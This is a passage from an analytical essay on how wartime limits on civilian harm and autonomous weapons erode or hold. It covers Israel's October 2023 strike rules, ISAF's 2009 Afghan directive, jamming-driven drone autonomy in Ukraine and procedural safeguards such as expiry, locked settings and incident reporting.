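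Robertson's reading seems better, but it offers little reassurance about the next war. The states that wrote the 1930 rules left out a 1922 proposal to prosecute offenders, as defence counsel noted in a speech in the Nuremberg Trials Project archive. Once the United States and Japan were at war, no major naval power remained neutral and able to enforce the rules, as the European powers had tried to do during the Spanish Civil War.

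### Israel's limits in October 2023

Israel loosened a numerical limit on civilian risk within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A December 2024 New York Times investigation drew on dozens of military documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Ynetnews' account of it, the Israeli military had previously approved most strikes only after officers concluded that no civilians would be hurt. It sometimes accepted a risk to five civilians, and rarely to ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, an order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk, including strikes on low-ranking fighters.

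The next night, another order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Twenty-five strikes at the new maximum would have used up that allowance, and the military was planning thousands. Commanders removed the daily limit two days later. Military sources told the newspaper that the limit had been a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, said officers might have read it as a quota. The casualty cut-off value that American forces once used carried the same danger.

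The military confirmed that its rules had changed, and said its methods had consistently complied with the law. It cited the scale of the attack and Hamas's use of tunnels and human shields, and called the situation unprecedented. A senior officer told the newspaper that the military had believed Israel's existence was at stake. Hamas fighters were still inside the country, and commanders feared an invasion from Lebanon. The commanders thought they had to strike thousands of targets quickly and couldn't send each decision to senior command.

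These reasons are serious, and a limit stricter than the law can be loosened without breaking the law. But the military removed two safeguards on the same day by raising the limit and letting more junior officers make the decision. It later halved the limit for low-priority targets, but JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the military's official tolerance for civilian casualties was still higher in December 2024 than before the war.

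### A limit that tightened in Afghanistan

In 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan (ISAF) tightened its rules in the middle of a war. On 2 July its new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, issued a tactical directive that told leaders to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. He accepted that this could put his own troops at greater risk, because he argued that ISAF would lose the war if it lost the support of the population.

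The evidence suggests that restraint worked. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) found that the number of civilian casualties ISAF caused per combat incident fell from about 0.04 to about 0.02. The UN mission in Afghanistan reported in *Afghan civilian casualties rise 31 per cent in first six months* (UNAMA, 2010) that civilian deaths from air attacks by ISAF and its allies fell by 64% between the first half of 2009 and the first half of 2010. Total civilian casualties rose by 31% over the same period, which the mission attributed to the Taliban and other insurgents.

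The 2009 directive probably deserves only part of the credit. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in June 2009, before the directive came out, aircraft were already using about half as many munitions as a year earlier. ISAF had issued similar directives in 2007 and 2008, but *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis study for the US Joint Staff, found that these had not reduced the worst incidents. Unlike in those years, commanders in 2009 kept reinforcing the directive, improved training and had a staff who counted casualties.

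Many soldiers hated the directive. One Ranger officer told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon that had a man seriously wounded by fire from a thick-walled compound. The platoon asked for a missile strike from a helicopter, but headquarters refused and told it to withdraw. The Joint Staff study found no apparent increase in friendly casualties overall, though that finding is unlikely to persuade the platoon. Felter and Shapiro add that the restrictions also protected Taliban fighters, which probably contributed to the rise in civilian deaths.

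The limit stayed in force mainly because commanders thought it would help them win. *From Principle to Practice*, a case study of American air strikes in Afghanistan, concludes that the US military tried seriously to reduce the danger to civilians only when its own doctrine called for winning over the population. Pressure from politicians and humanitarian groups had little immediate effect. A force fighting an invading army on open farmland may see no military benefit in protecting civilians. The limits on autonomous weapons most likely to last there are those that protect the force's own troops and aircraft.

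### How jamming pushes towards autonomy in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link that carries video to a pilot, and jamming often breaks that link as the drone nears its target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. It would also need fewer skilled pilots.

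The best-established use is semi-autonomous guidance for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone on course if the link fails. Ukraine's security service said that some drones in its June 2025 raid on Russian airbases used AI to continue along planned routes after they lost their signal.

Evidence that drones choose targets themselves is weaker. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets on its own. This is Ukraine's account of an enemy weapon, and it doesn't show how often the drone did this in combat. The attacks near Bakhmut in 2024 and in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes, are stronger evidence because people died in them.

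Makers' announcements show even less about combat. Auterion, a drone software company, said in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, and that the kits could track moving targets despite jamming. An order that large shows demand for autonomy but not how often the kits hit the right target.

A drone could come to choose its own targets through a series of software updates. One version keeps it on the pilot's chosen target for the last 500 metres. The next finds the target again if smoke hides it, and a later one attacks a similar vehicle nearby if the original target has gone. By then the drone is choosing targets, although perhaps nobody ever decided to field an autonomous weapon. Germany's orders to its submarines loosened step by step in much the same way.

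Jamming doesn't make this inevitable, because both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. But it gives commanders a practical way to keep a person in charge, whereas submarine captains had none to rescue a merchant crew. A rule that drones must return when they lose their link is more likely to last if the army also buys drones that rarely lose it.

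### What could make a limit harder to abandon

Suppose that two weeks into the campaign, the division commander in the radar hunt wants the munitions to search alone for 40 minutes instead of 10 after losing their links. Several measures could block the change.

*A higher signature* is already part of the example rules, since only the theatre commander can loosen a limit. This safeguard fails when the higher authority wants the change too, as Stark did. Also requiring a civilian minister's signature would make it stronger. In 1941, the navy secretary would at least have had to decide on the record, though he might have approved the change.

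Under *automatic expiry*, the stricter rule returns unless someone renews the waiver. A waiver under Directive 3000.09 has no fixed end, but a protocol could make each one lapse after 14 days. Renewal could become a habit, since a year-long war would need about 26 signatures and the later ones might get little thought. Each renewal should therefore come with a list of the mistaken attacks since the previous renewal.

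*Notice to the legislature* makes officials write down a reason that critics may later read, but it can easily come too late. The Pentagon has 30 days to tell Congress about a waiver, and Israel's daily limit lasted only two days. Legislators may also be as angry or frightened as everyone else at the start of a war.

*Locked settings* would make the munition's software reject any timer above ten minutes unless headquarters supplied a key. This is the best protection against an exhausted crew, but it fails if headquarters gives every unit the key for convenience or if technicians near the front install different software. A lock can also preserve a mistake, as it would have in 2003, when Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were too broad. Crews should therefore be able to tighten a setting without a key. They should need the key for changes that are neither tighter nor looser, such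 as moving the boundary five kilometres east, which protects one village and exposes another.

Preserved attack records let investigators check whether crews followed the rules. The records are weakest for a munition that has lost its communications link, but the crew can record the munition's settings before launch and store a copy outside the division. That copy would show that someone had changed the timer to 40 minutes, even if nobody knew what the munition hit.

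*Incident reporting* can reveal a pattern that no single unit would notice, which is the purpose of the repository in the Senate committee's draft. Reporting takes people and time. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that reliable figures on civilian casualties in Afghanistan existed only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. A unit that reports its incidents honestly may also look more dangerous than one that reports nothing.

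*Suspension after a set number of wrong attacks* doesn't depend on a commander deciding to stop, but it gives units a reason to hide their errors. A Ranger commander told Felter and Shapiro that his men followed the Afghan directive partly because they feared getting their task force shut down. The same fear could keep a unit from reporting that it had destroyed a tractor by mistake. Counting wrong attacks therefore requires sources outside the unit, such as satellite pictures, hospitals and local residents. Suspension can also fail if the force redefines what counts as a wrong attack, as navies did when they decided that armed merchant ships were no longer merchant ships, so people who want the weapon back in use shouldn't classify the attacks.

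These measures can make it harder for a government to drop its limits by accident or without anyone taking responsibility, but they cannot stop a government that openly decides to drop them.

### When should the rules change?

Sometimes a limit ought to change, because one that is too rigid can protect fewer people than a more flexible one. The Protocol's broad protection made sense for ships that posed no threat, but many British merchant ships became a threat once they carried guns. The Protocol had no procedure for taking this into account, so a captain could either follow a rule that might get his crew killed or ignore it. Captains ignored it, and unarmed neutral ships lost their protection too. A revised rule that allowed attacks on armed ships might have saved some of the unarmed ones.

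Planners also can't foresee everything. McChrystal wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation on a complex battlefield, and asked his troops to follow his intent. War on the Rocks reports that critics of stricter civilian protection think habits from counterinsurgency would make soldiers hesitate in a large conventional war and lead to more deaths. The article replies that large battles in crowded areas put civilians in even more danger. Both points can be true, so planners have reason to review the limits when the type of war changes, but not to assume the limits should be looser.

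General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in July 2010, gave a good example of a reasoned revision. Soldiers had complained that the directive stopped them from defending themselves, and some complaints had reached Congress. Within weeks, Petraeus issued a new version that treated protecting Afghan civilians and protecting troops as equal moral duties, and barred lower commanders from adding their own restrictions. He still told forces to redouble their efforts to avoid civilian deaths. Petraeus was responsible for the rule, and he changed it in writing, for a reason that others could dispute, while his staff kept counting casualties.

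Stark's message of February 1941 is closer to quiet erosion. He left the treaty's wording unchanged but told an admiral to make an assumption about all the ships in an area, under which the treaty no longer protected them. Israel's orders of October 2023 fall somewhere in between. They were written down, with reasons, but the public learned the details more than a year later.

Whether a limit should be loosened also depends on what has changed. If everyone has left the town in the radar hunt, the two-kilometre zone around it protects few people, and the theatre commander could reasonably shrink it after checking that the town is empty. If instead the air force is losing more aircraft than it expected, destroying a radar has become more valuable, but the zone still protects as many people as before. The law lets commanders weigh that value. But in almost any war they will sooner or later have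 this reason to loosen a limit, so a protocol that lets them act on it too easily will hardly restrict them.

The request for 40 minutes of unsupervised searching is of this second kind. The theatre commander might still grant it, but should first ask whether better links or another weapon would solve the problem. Any approval should cover only areas that reconnaissance has just found empty, and should expire after a few days unless the commander renews it.
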